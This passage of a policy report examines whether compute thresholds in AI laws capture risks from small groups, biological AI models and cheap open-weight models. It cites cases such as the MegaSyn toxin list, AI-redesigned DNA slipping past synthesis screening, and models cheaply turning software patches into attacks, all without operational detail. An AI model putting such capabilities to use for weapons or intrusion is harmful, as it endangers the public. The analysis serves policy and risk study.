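Small groups can also make these discoveries themselves. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 techniques used to pre-train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two of the best open-weight models of their time. For each technique, he added up the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

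Many of the 36 techniques took very little computation to develop. The experiments behind the Transformer, the 2017 design used in most language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. One Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed would do the same amount in a day and a half. Nine of the techniques took a negligible number of operations, often because they reorganised a calculation without changing its result and so needed no large training run to show that they worked. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a way of splitting a model across many chips, required computing power equal to about fifty Nvidia H100s.

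Barnett then asked which techniques researchers could still have developed under a strict limit on compute. Either a cap at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, or a cap of eight H100 GPUs would have allowed about half of them. The compute totals leave out failed experiments and any techniques that companies kept secret, so the true amounts were higher. But researchers under a cap would have used their compute more carefully.

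Among techniques that took more than negligible compute to develop, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, which is beyond the reach of most small groups but only a hundredth of the American state threshold. A university team can therefore publish a method that lets everyone develop dangerous capabilities with less compute, without training a dangerous model itself, and no law that regulates finished models by their size would require anyone to review its work.

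### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Better algorithms reduce the cost of training from scratch, but small groups more often start from a model that someone else has trained. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to reach frontier capabilities below a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute on each answer. The first three favour small groups because another developer has already paid for most of the training.

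In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and the highest share they knew of for a large model was 14%. But improvements after pre-training can raise performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. An open model trained with 10^25 FLOP could therefore come to perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, while its official total barely changed. The top of that range is past the American threshold. These gains are an upper limit for a small group, since the original developer will usually have made many of the improvements before releasing the model.

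Heim and Koessler recommended leaving fine-tuning out of the count of training compute. They argued that it was small, and that so many developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly that measuring it each time would be impractical. The first reason has since weakened, because companies now put far more effort into reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3. Their pre-training losses were about the same, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. These look like scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. If they are, the gap equals about 16 months of progress by the world's best models.

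Mowshowitz finds the same pattern across OpenAI's figures. Pre-training loss changed little between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, so nearly all the company's progress between them came from later stages of training and from reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures, and it also credits reasoning models.

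Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned lawmakers about this. While scale was the main route to better models, he argued, regulators could easily find the few companies buying huge numbers of chips and roughly predict what each new model would be able to do. He thought pre-training might be reaching its limits, in which case compute-based laws would target the wrong thing. The fall in OpenAI's loss during 2026 suggests that pre-training was still far from its limits, but his warning about other routes to capability has held up better.

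Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how much of the improvement in open-weight models comes from outside pre-training. He compared 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and found that, among models with equally good pre-training, scores on the Epoch index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of their improvement (52%, with a range of 35% to 75%) came from outside pre-training. The share would probably be higher at a fixed amount of compute, because it would also include gains from better pre-training algorithms.

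None of this shows that a small group could make such gains itself. Reinforcement learning on a large model takes many chips and skilled staff, so for now it mainly helps rich developers. Small groups benefit later, when one of those developers publishes the improved model's weights for free.

### Distillation and more computation at the time of use

Distillation benefits small groups more directly, because a student model can stay below the threshold and go unflagged even if its teacher is above it. The threshold still flags the teacher, so a regulator could learn about a dangerous capability before many student models acquire it, if someone tests for it.

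Two related methods shrink an existing model. Quantization stores its parameters with fewer digits, and pruning removes the parts that contribute least. Both make a model easier to run on ordinary hardware, which matters most to people with limited computing power.

A developer can also let a model work longer on each problem without changing the model, by having it reason through more steps or produce many answers and pick the best. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a capability which needs 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 if the model can work longer. The EU's threshold and President Biden's did not count computation at the time of use, and the three state laws also count only training.

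This extra computation moves the cost from training to use. A company serving millions of people has to pay it for every request, whereas a small group that needs a single good answer pays it once. The group may not need much hardware either. Barnett estimates in *The Closing Window* that a model trained on 10,000 to 100,000 chips can run on a few, though he adds that the largest gains may still require a large cluster. Longer computation probably helps rich developers mainly to reach new capabilities, and small groups mainly to complete isolated tasks that an existing model can almost do. Distributed training, which spreads one run over many sites, does not reduce the compute a model needs, but it could make a large run harder to notice.

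Measuring loss, as Pachocki proposes, would solve only part of this problem. Loss reflects better pre-training algorithms, which a count of operations misses. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would also overlook small groups, because a group that fine-tunes an open model starts from a base model whose loss somebody else has already determined. Developers may also be able to manipulate the measure. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be as capable as its developer liked.

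### How many models will cross the thresholds

While dangerous capabilities may move down to smaller models, the number of models above each compute threshold is growing. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that number to 2028 in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They first projected the world's total compute for AI, which they expected to grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when about 90% of training compute typically went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest.

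The simulation ran 1,000 times with different assumptions, including the largest model's share of the total (from 5% to 50%). The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% range in brackets.

| Training compute | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
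| Above 10^27 FLOP | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

Kumar and Manning checked their method by applying it to 2020–2023, and every actual count fell within the predicted range. However, they had fitted the method to data that included those years, which weakens the check. Their database contains only notable models, so the medians are probably too low, but some of the models they count will never be on sale in Europe or the United States. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, cites a separate projection by Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will have passed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2027 figure is towards the low end of Kumar and Manning's range for that year.

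Few of these models will come from small groups, because a training run of 10^26 FLOP will still cost about $27 million in 2028 if hardware improves at the rate used earlier. Most of the additional false alarms would involve mid-sized firms' models and big companies' lesser models. In the American states, the revenue test would exempt the mid-sized firms from the heavier duties.

A regulator could keep the number of flagged models steady by tying the threshold to the largest model so far. Kumar and Manning expect about 15 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest. But such a threshold would rise as the compute needed for any given capability fell, so it would miss increasingly capable models. Erben and colleagues, cited in Ansari's paper on hardware, would raise the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. Raising it would cut false alarms in Europe but would also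 leave some capable models unflagged.

### Critics and defenders

In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 article in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, policy analyst Dean Ball argued that neither a fixed nor a rising threshold could work for long. American banks generally want to grow even though larger banks face stricter rules. AI developers, by contrast, already want to use less compute because it costs money, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. As an example of improving efficiency, Ball cited an open model from the company Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with about one-eighteenth as many parameters. He wrote that if governments keep raising the threshold to follow the frontier, smaller developers will soon match the regulated models with much less compute, so the rule will do little for safety. If governments leave the threshold unchanged,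 it will eventually cover much of the industry.

Heim and Koessler answer that a developer cannot easily evade a threshold, because with the same methods, less compute produces a weaker model. They expect better algorithms to change this relationship gradually, giving regulators time to adjust. That seems right on the slowest estimate of h, under which the compute needed for a given capability would take more than six years to fall from 10^26 to 10^23 FLOP. On the fastest estimate it would take 20 months, and a legislature could easily spend that long amending a law.

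Ball and Transformer disagree less than they seem to. Ball objects that a compute threshold cannot track a capability as it spreads, while Transformer claims only that a threshold can identify the capability when it first appears. Ball would even keep reporting requirements for the largest training runs, but he thought further rules for the largest companies would add little because those companies already tested their models.

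The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued more broadly in 2024, according to Ansari's summary, that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Heim and Koessler replied that she had overlooked what regulators use thresholds for. Their reply works as long as a threshold only triggers notification and testing, since an unreliable first filter can still save a lot of effort. It would not justify using compute alone to ban a model or declare one safe.

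In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado objects that two models with identical capabilities can face different rules because one took more compute to train. She wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. That would be fairer to developers, but someone would have to test a model to know whether the definition covered it, which again involves the expense that Transformer warned about. Maldonado also wants to keep the category narrow, so most small groups would probably remain outside it.

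These criticisms all concern general-purpose models, for which compute is at least a rough guide to capability. Governments can respond by changing the threshold, adding a capability test or accepting that the threshold gives only early warning. The objection about specialised models, which Governor Newsom raised in his veto, is more fundamental. The scaling laws behind the thresholds describe how well general-purpose models predict broad data, while the danger of a specialised model depends mainly on its subject. A general threshold low enough to cover a DNA model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would also cover many ordinary language models. In the database that Kumar and Manning used, 19 language models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2023. Heim and Koessler concede that some models with little training compute could pose significant risks, and they leave part of that problem to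 other regulation.

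## Who checks the biological AI models that universities build?

Biological AI models are the clearest example of capability developed outside the large AI companies. Universities build most of the published models and rarely use enough computation to reach any threshold now in force. None of the frontier AI laws requires anyone to check such a model before its release.

These models learn from biological data much as a language model learns from text. Biologists can write a protein or a stretch of DNA as a string of letters, and a model trained on millions of these strings becomes good at estimating which changes will preserve or ruin a molecule's function. Some models only make predictions, such as a protein's shape or the effect of a mutation. Others propose new proteins, drug molecules or DNA sequences with a property the researcher specifies. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*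 (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that researchers used protein language models during the Covid-19 pandemic to predict which variants would escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines.

Such predictions can also be misused, though Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, thinks that most biological tools present limited risks. He worries about the minority that could help someone design a pathogen more transmissible or deadlier than any known one. Experts might learn something new from a biological tool, whereas the usual worry about chatbots is that novices will use them to learn what experts already know.

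### The drug-design model that proposed poisons

MegaSyn, the drug-design tool that produced the list of toxic molecules, belonged to Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company that made the episode public in 2022. Such tools generate candidate molecules and score them, normally giving toxic ones lower scores. According to Chan and colleagues, the researchers simply reversed that part of the scoring.

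The case shows that a safety feature can become a hazard. A drug developer needs a good toxicity predictor to keep patients safe, but a better predictor is also more useful to someone who wants to harm people. Removing the predictor would make the model less useful for drug development.

The exercise is good evidence that a small company can build a tool with a dangerous use without intending to, but weak evidence about how much harm would follow. It does not show that the new molecules would be as poisonous as the model predicted, that anyone could make them, or that a person without training in chemistry could have run the exercise. The known chemical weapons on the list suggest that the model was working properly, but an attacker would hardly need AI to learn about those. The exercise also provides little evidence about pandemics, because a toxic chemical cannot spread from person to person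 as a virus can.

### What Epoch AI found in 1,196 models

In 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published a database of 1,196 AI models in biology, nearly all released since September 2024. Its staff searched three academic databases and got about 34,000 results. A language model discarded irrelevant papers, first by title and abstract and then by full text. A second language model extracted details such as each model's size, training data and safeguards. Staff reviewed 72 "notable" models by hand. A model could qualify as notable if, for example, it was published in *Nature* or *Science*, had more than 100 citations or came from a prominent developer. AI alone annotated the other 1,124, except that staff checked every entry that reported a safeguard.

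Universities produced the vast majority of the models, followed by research institutes and then companies. The United States and China together accounted for most of them. About 29% of the models with a known developer were jointly built by organisations in more than one country, so a national rule would often apply to only part of a team.

Among the notable models the order reverses, and companies are far more prominent than universities. This is partly because Epoch AI included frontier language models, which come from large companies, and counted work by well-known AI developers as notable. Still, the reversal is a reason not to treat biological AI as purely academic, because the models that other scientists notice and build on come disproportionately from organisations with more money.

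Epoch AI looked for three kinds of precaution. A risk assessment is a formal process before release, such as consulting biosecurity experts. An evaluation tests whether the model can actually do something dangerous. A safeguard had to be something the developer had actually done, and a sentence in the paper acknowledging the risk did not count. Overall, 2.5% of the models had a documented risk assessment, 2.3% an evaluation and 3.2% a safeguard. The published percentages are precise enough to recover the approximate number of models behind them:

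| Documented precaution | Frontier language models (about 22) | All other models (about 1,174) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 18 | 12 |
| Risk-related evaluation | 19 | 9 |
| Any safeguard | 21 (95%) | 17 (1.4%) |

The 1.4% figure covers every model that is not a frontier language model, including hundreds of obscure ones. Safeguards are somewhat more common among prominent biological models. About 25 of the 72 notable models had safeguards. If those 72 included all 22 frontier language models, roughly 4 of the other 50 (8%) had them.

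Most of these models probably need no safeguard. Models for protein engineering and small-molecule design make up nearly half of the database, and a tool that predicts how tightly a drug binds to its target may have no realistic harmful use. Fewer models predict the properties of pathogens. As a rough indication of their number, 38 of the 1,009 models with known training data used GISAID, a collection of influenza and coronavirus sequences. The share of pathogen models with safeguards would be the most useful figure, but Epoch AI's public analysis gives only the share for all models.

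The method could also make safeguards look rarer than they are. Staff checked the safeguards that the language model found, but they looked for ones it might have missed only among the notable models. A team that took precautions without describing them in its paper would count as having taken none. On the other hand, Epoch AI did not judge whether any safeguard worked. It also excluded about 165 papers that it would have had to buy individually, and it has little information about models that drug and biotechnology companies keep private. MegaSyn would have been one of those if its owner had not disclosed it.

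In an earlier Epoch AI dataset, Villalobos and Atanasov covered more than 360 models, favoring recent and influential ones, and found safeguards in fewer than 3%. The newer database includes far more minor models and adds the frontier language models, so the two figures are not really comparable and show no clear trend.

### Why a compute threshold misses them

Epoch AI has training compute estimates for only a small subset of the models, ranging from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. An A100 chip at its rated speed would finish the smallest of these training runs in about five minutes. The largest are a hundredth of the American state threshold. Epoch AI puts the cost of a 10^24 FLOP run in the high millions of dollars, well above the roughly $1 million that Anderljung and colleagues' 2023 estimate implies, but most biological models are trained with far less compute than 10^24 FLOP.

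Even a much lower compute threshold would be a poor guide. Epoch AI thinks that biological models depend more on the quantity and quality of their data than on compute, and that compute may matter even less for the abilities most open to misuse. While President Biden's order was in force, Halstead counted only three publicly known models that seemed to exceed the order's biological threshold of 10^23 FLOP, including Galactica, a language model for science. A developer could also have avoided that threshold by adding enough other data that the model no longer counted as "primarily" biological.

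Some evidence suggests that small, specialised models often perform better than general-purpose ones. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, a review of the field for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, cites a November 2025 benchmarking study in which general-purpose DNA models did worse than specialised ones at predicting how strongly cells express a gene. Fine-tuning may close that gap, and it takes little compute. In Epoch AI's database, 253 models (about one in five) are fine-tuned versions of an existing model, and 58 of those build on ESM-2, a single family of protein language models. The developer of a popular base model therefore makes choices that affect dozens of later teams, most of which will never train a large model themselves.

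### The Global Risk Index

Finding out which tools deserve attention requires examining what each one does. RAND, an American research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, did this in the Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools. One of the researchers explains the method in a presentation, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026). The team divided the field into eight categories, from protein engineering to the automation of experiments, and collected 1,131 tools from a literature search, expert suggestions and a smaller targeted search. (Chan and colleagues give the total as 1,107.) It identified 367 that might be at the frontier of their category and chose 57 of those for detailed assessment, aiming for a variety of tasks, designs and potentially harmful capabilities.

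The researchers rated each of the 57 tools for capabilities relevant to misuse, and separately for maturity and availability, then combined the ratings into a three-level score. Thirteen tools were rated red, a high priority for action, and 15 amber, to be considered case by case. The other 29 needed no immediate action. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, several red tools have functions such as predicting mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity.

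Eight of the 13 red tools (61.5%) were fully open source, but availability was part of the score, so open tools were more likely to be rated red. Chan and colleagues report a more informative result from the same study, which found no correlation between a tool's capabilities for misuse and how accessible it was. This suggests that developers were not holding back their most dangerous tools, since those tools would then have been harder to get.

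The 13 red tools are 23% of the 57 assessed, but this is not an estimate for biological AI in general, because the team chose tools from the frontier and for variety. A red rating is also not a test result. The researchers recommended urgent testing of the priority tools, which suggests that they based their scores mostly on what developers had written about their tools. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not name the tools it assessed, so outsiders cannot easily check the scores. Publishing a ranked list of the most dangerous free software in biology could help people misuse it, but without one, a university with a red-rated tool on its website might not know unless someone tells it privately.

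### Why academic teams rarely test for danger

Testing a biological model for danger is harder than testing a chatbot, so Epoch AI's figures don't necessarily show negligence by academics. A company can ask its chatbot for dangerous information that experts already have and see whether it answers. Halstead points out that to find out whether a biological model can design a new dangerous virus, a tester would have to produce such a design, and might then have to make the virus to learn whether the design worked. The test could therefore create the information it was meant to guard against. He suggests that governments instead survey the published literature for signs of dangerous capabilities, and RAND and CLTR later did something close to this.

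Safeguards are also harder to apply to biological models. Nearly all the frontier language models with safeguards have filters that check requests or answers during use, but only about one of the 17 other models has them. A filter works when the developer runs the model on its own computers, but a user who has downloaded the model can delete the filter. Many biologists publish on principle, so that others can check and extend their work. In Epoch AI's database, 58% of models come with open code for running them and 23% with open weights, while fewer than 4% are available only through an interface that the developer controls.

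A team that publishes its model's weights can still leave dangerous data out of the training set. The developers of the DNA model Evo 2 excluded viruses known to infect humans. Chan and colleagues report that researchers later fine-tuned the published model on data from such viruses, and that it gained a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity. The exclusion therefore made misuse harder but did not prevent it. How much harder depends on how easily people can obtain the missing data and how much skill the fine-tuning takes.

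### How much real danger is there?

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), the best-known sceptical reading, reviewed the published studies and concluded that existing biological tools posed no immediate risk. The researchers knew of no case of anyone using a biological AI tool to cause real-world harm. Most of them worked at universities and research institutes, but several worked at the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, which have a commercial interest in the conclusion.

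Peppin and colleagues mainly argue that a design is only an early step towards an attack. An attacker would still have to turn it into a living organism, grow and test it, and release it. Each step takes equipment, materials and practical skill that people learn in the lab rather than from a manual. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access. They add that the tools were unreliable. For instance, AlphaFold's predicted protein structures worked less well in drug design than structures measured by experiment. They also expected progress to be slow and irregular, because biological data are expensive to produce and often proprietary.

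The lack of known misuse is not very reassuring. Biological attacks are rare with or without AI, so a few quiet years would be likely even if the tools had raised the risk considerably. The argument about laboratory skill is better, and later evidence supports it. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised trial with 153 participants in which access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly help novices complete laboratory tasks related to virus work. But this argument applies mostly to novices. A trained virologist already has the skills and might lack a new design. Thirty thousand people is a small share of humanity, but it is hard to be sure that none of them would cause harm, and many presumably work in the kind of institution that builds these models.

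The strongest new evidence of what these models can do comes from viruses that infect only bacteria. Researchers used Evo and Evo 2 to generate complete genomes modelled on a small, well-studied virus of this kind, and 16 of the resulting viruses worked in the laboratory. Models had previously designed working parts but not whole viruses. A later analysis found that the viable designs stayed close to known sequences, so the advance is smaller than it first appeared. Chan and colleagues report that, as of September 2026, no published study had shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory.

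Some later evidence supports the sceptics. Teran describes early 2026 as a period of steady refinement, and found that large biological models still struggled to predict the effects of viral mutations, especially in cases unlike their training data. RAND put several tools on its red list for a similar ability. Both findings could be true if the danger comes from purpose-built tools, which tend to be better at specific tasks. RAND's team may also have relied too heavily on some developers' descriptions, and only tests of the particular tools could settle the question.

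Other results weaken the claim that only sophisticated users could benefit. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that AI agents built on language models could handle the first steps of using biological tools. If agents also become good at the later steps, users will need to know less about programming and the tools themselves, though they would still have to do the laboratory work. Microsoft researchers also showed that a later barrier was weaker than it seemed, because AI-redesigned sequences could get past the screening software of companies that sell synthetic DNA. Zakaria reports that the discovery prompted work on better screening.

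Peppin and colleagues' judgement about immediate danger has held up reasonably well, but their confidence that development would be slow looks weaker after the work on bacterial viruses. They called it irresponsible to dismiss the risk, and they wanted researchers to pay more attention to models built for biology and less to general-purpose AI. They agree with Halstead and the index on that point, although most of the legislation has focused on general-purpose AI.

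Development of these models may also shift from universities to companies. Teran reports that important datasets are becoming proprietary, that large AI companies are investing heavily in biology, and that cuts to American research funding have left some academic laboratories unable to start new projects. If the best models move into companies that do not share them, outsiders will find it harder both to misuse the models and to learn what they can do.

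### Does federal research policy cover computational work?

American universities already accept government rules on dangerous experiments as a condition of federal funding. A 2024 policy covered research on biological agents and toxins that could pose serious risks when enhanced. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, the president signed an executive order requiring the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The office approved the replacement on 20 July 2026, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a page from ASPR, the federal health preparedness agency.

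The new U.S. policy bars federal support for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) summarises this as work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, which include making it spread more easily or undermining vaccines. Training a model on virus sequences does not change any biological agent, so the ban does not seem to cover purely computational work, even if the model predicts exactly the changes that a laboratory would be forbidden to make with federal money. The ban would become relevant only when someone used the prediction in laboratory work.

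Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government chose not to prohibit funding for biological research that uses AI when it wrote the policy, and will instead convene a group of agencies to monitor the field. Monitoring may lead to rules later, but it does not require anyone to review a particular model before release.

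The policy's other provisions might apply more broadly than the ban. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) mentions stronger review and reporting requirements for "all life sciences research". A federally funded project to model virus evolution could plausibly fit that description, so a funding agency might ask the team about the project's risks. How often this happens will depend on how agencies interpret the requirements and whether their reviewers think to ask about publishing the model's weights as well as about experiments.

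A start-up funded by private investment would probably escape even this. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that American oversight of research applies mainly to federally funded work and leaves gaps elsewhere. For most teams, the only check before release is one they choose to run themselves. RAND is developing a calculator for that purpose. Developers will enter a model's characteristics and their release plans, and the calculator will estimate the risk and suggest voluntary safeguards, but it will not certify that a model is safe.

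## What can small groups do with general-purpose AI?

While a university that trains a new DNA model may create an ability that nobody had before, small groups that work with language models usually build on abilities that a much richer company has already paid to develop. Their additions are often cheap but can still be dangerous. The more a group builds on existing models, the more its abilities depend on which models the large developers release, when, and with what safeguards.

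### How far open-weight models trail the best

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open-weight models lag behind closed models, which are available only through their developers' services. It uses an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A closed model had first reached the same score 93 days before that date. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures change constantly. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared.

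Government testers have concentrated on hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), used 70 short tasks and several simulated computer networks that a model must attack without help. One network requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier, and on the networks it matched ones released nearly seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the same model and got similar results. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, October 2026) examined its successor, GLM-5.3.

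*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models had a much longer lag on tests with secret questions than on public ones. Developers may be tuning these models to the public tests, deliberately or not. If so, a small group with an unusual task will find a downloaded model less useful than its public scores suggest.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
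| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General ability of GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
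| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Downloadable models can become more dangerous even when their lag behind closed models stays the same, because the closed models keep improving. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concluded that the gap in hacking ability had broadly held since July. But the closed models had made some of their largest jumps that spring. By November, anyone could download a model that matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June, on three new simulated networks. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network. The networks in the July study had no human defenders, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company's network.

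The developers of these open models are not small groups, but many of them use less compute than the laws' thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and that several leading open models from the second half of 2025 took between 4 and 5 × 10^24. These totals are about half the EU's threshold for systemic risk and roughly a twentieth of the American states' threshold. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, close to the 150 of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier and may have trained with ten times as much compute. A small group can therefore use a very capable model that was trained with too little compute to meet any of these thresholds.

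### How soon a capable model runs on cheap hardware

Downloading a model is free, but running the largest ones takes expensive machines. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would take up 550 gigabytes. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so a hobbyist would need 18 of them to hold the model.

Smaller models can run on a single graphics card, but they lag further behind the best models. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks.

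A group can pay per use instead of buying hardware, and the prices are low. AISI calculated that one long attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today will cost $100 to $200 in a year.

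Some harmful tasks are already cheap. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) studied the period between a software maker publishing a security fix and users receiving it. GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A criminal could afford this as easily as a research team could, without having to train a model.

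### What low training costs leave out

Headlines about powerful models trained for a few thousand dollars suggest that small groups hardly need the large developers. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) presents one such model, VibeThinker-1.5B, which scored 74.4 on AIME25, a set of hard problems from an American school mathematics competition. MiniMax-M1, which has about 300 times as many parameters, scored 74.6. VibeThinker's training took 3,900 hours of chip time, or $7,800 at $2 an hour, compared with $535,000 for MiniMax-M1.

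Both prices cover only post-training, meaning everything after pre-training. Weibo, the Chinese social media company that developed VibeThinker, started from an Alibaba mathematics model, which was built on a general model that Alibaba had trained on about 18 trillion tokens. Training that 1.5-billion-parameter general model took about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, using the standard estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. At the price implied by Anderljung and colleagues' estimate, that would cost around $160,000, about 20 times the advertised $7,800. The advertised figure also leaves out salaries, which Weibo can easily pay.

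University teams borrow in the same way. According to *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), DeepScaleR, a reasoning model of the same size, cost about $4,500 to train. Its academic developers started from a model that DeepSeek had made by distilling its own R1 into one of Alibaba's models. The paper argues that reinforcement learning of this kind is "sparse policy selection, not capability learning", meaning that it mostly teaches a model to choose better among things it could already do. If that is right, such training is cheap largely because it adds so little to the model's abilities.

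Training can matter for safety even when it only makes an existing ability more reliable. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026), researchers trained a small Alibaba model on one narrow hacking task for an estimated $121, which raised its success rate from 40.8% to 93.3%. An attacker is much better off with a method that works nine times out of ten than with one that fails more often than not. The trained model was also about 83 times cheaper per success than Claude Opus 4.7, and it runs on the user's own machine, so no outside company sees what it does. But the result covers only that one task and is little evidence of whether the same money could train a model to hack in general.

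Some small training runs produce impressive results on much harder problems. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) trained an existing 30-billion-parameter model on 338,000 worked examples, followed by 200 steps of reinforcement learning. A comparable model from another developer had used about 26.6 million examples. But the number of steps understates the cost of training reasoning models. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the Olmo 3 models, attributes much of the expense to the practice answers the model writes during reinforcement learning, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens each.

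*Puro-2B* (2026) gives a better idea of what a poorly funded group can do without building on an existing model. It trained a model with about 2 billion parameters on gaming graphics cards for less than $5,090, which seems to include pre-training. The goal was to match Qwen2-1.5B, a small model that Alibaba had released two years earlier. For about the price of DeepScaleR's training, a group that starts from scratch therefore gets a model well short of anything dangerous. Better algorithms will let groups train more capable models for the same money, but for now building on an existing model is far more effective.

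### What four small teams built

Researchers at New York University built a prototype of AI-powered ransomware, which is malicious software that locks a victim's files and demands money. While testing it, they uploaded it to VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking. The security company ESET found it there, named it PromptLock, and announced it in August 2025 as the first known AI-powered ransomware. ESET had not seen anyone use it in an attack, and then updated its announcement to say that it was the researchers' prototype.

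*Ransomware 3.0*, the New York University team's paper, describes a program that used a language model for the parts of an attack that would normally need a skilled person. The team estimated that a complete run would use about 70 cents' worth of a commercial model's output. The sample that ESET found used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI had released three weeks before ESET's announcement. The university said that the team had followed institutional ethical guidelines and worked in a controlled laboratory, and that the prototype would not function outside it, but the guidelines did not prevent the confusion over the uploaded file. No victims are known to have been harmed. Security companies got an early look at a method that criminals might adopt, although criminals could also read the paper.

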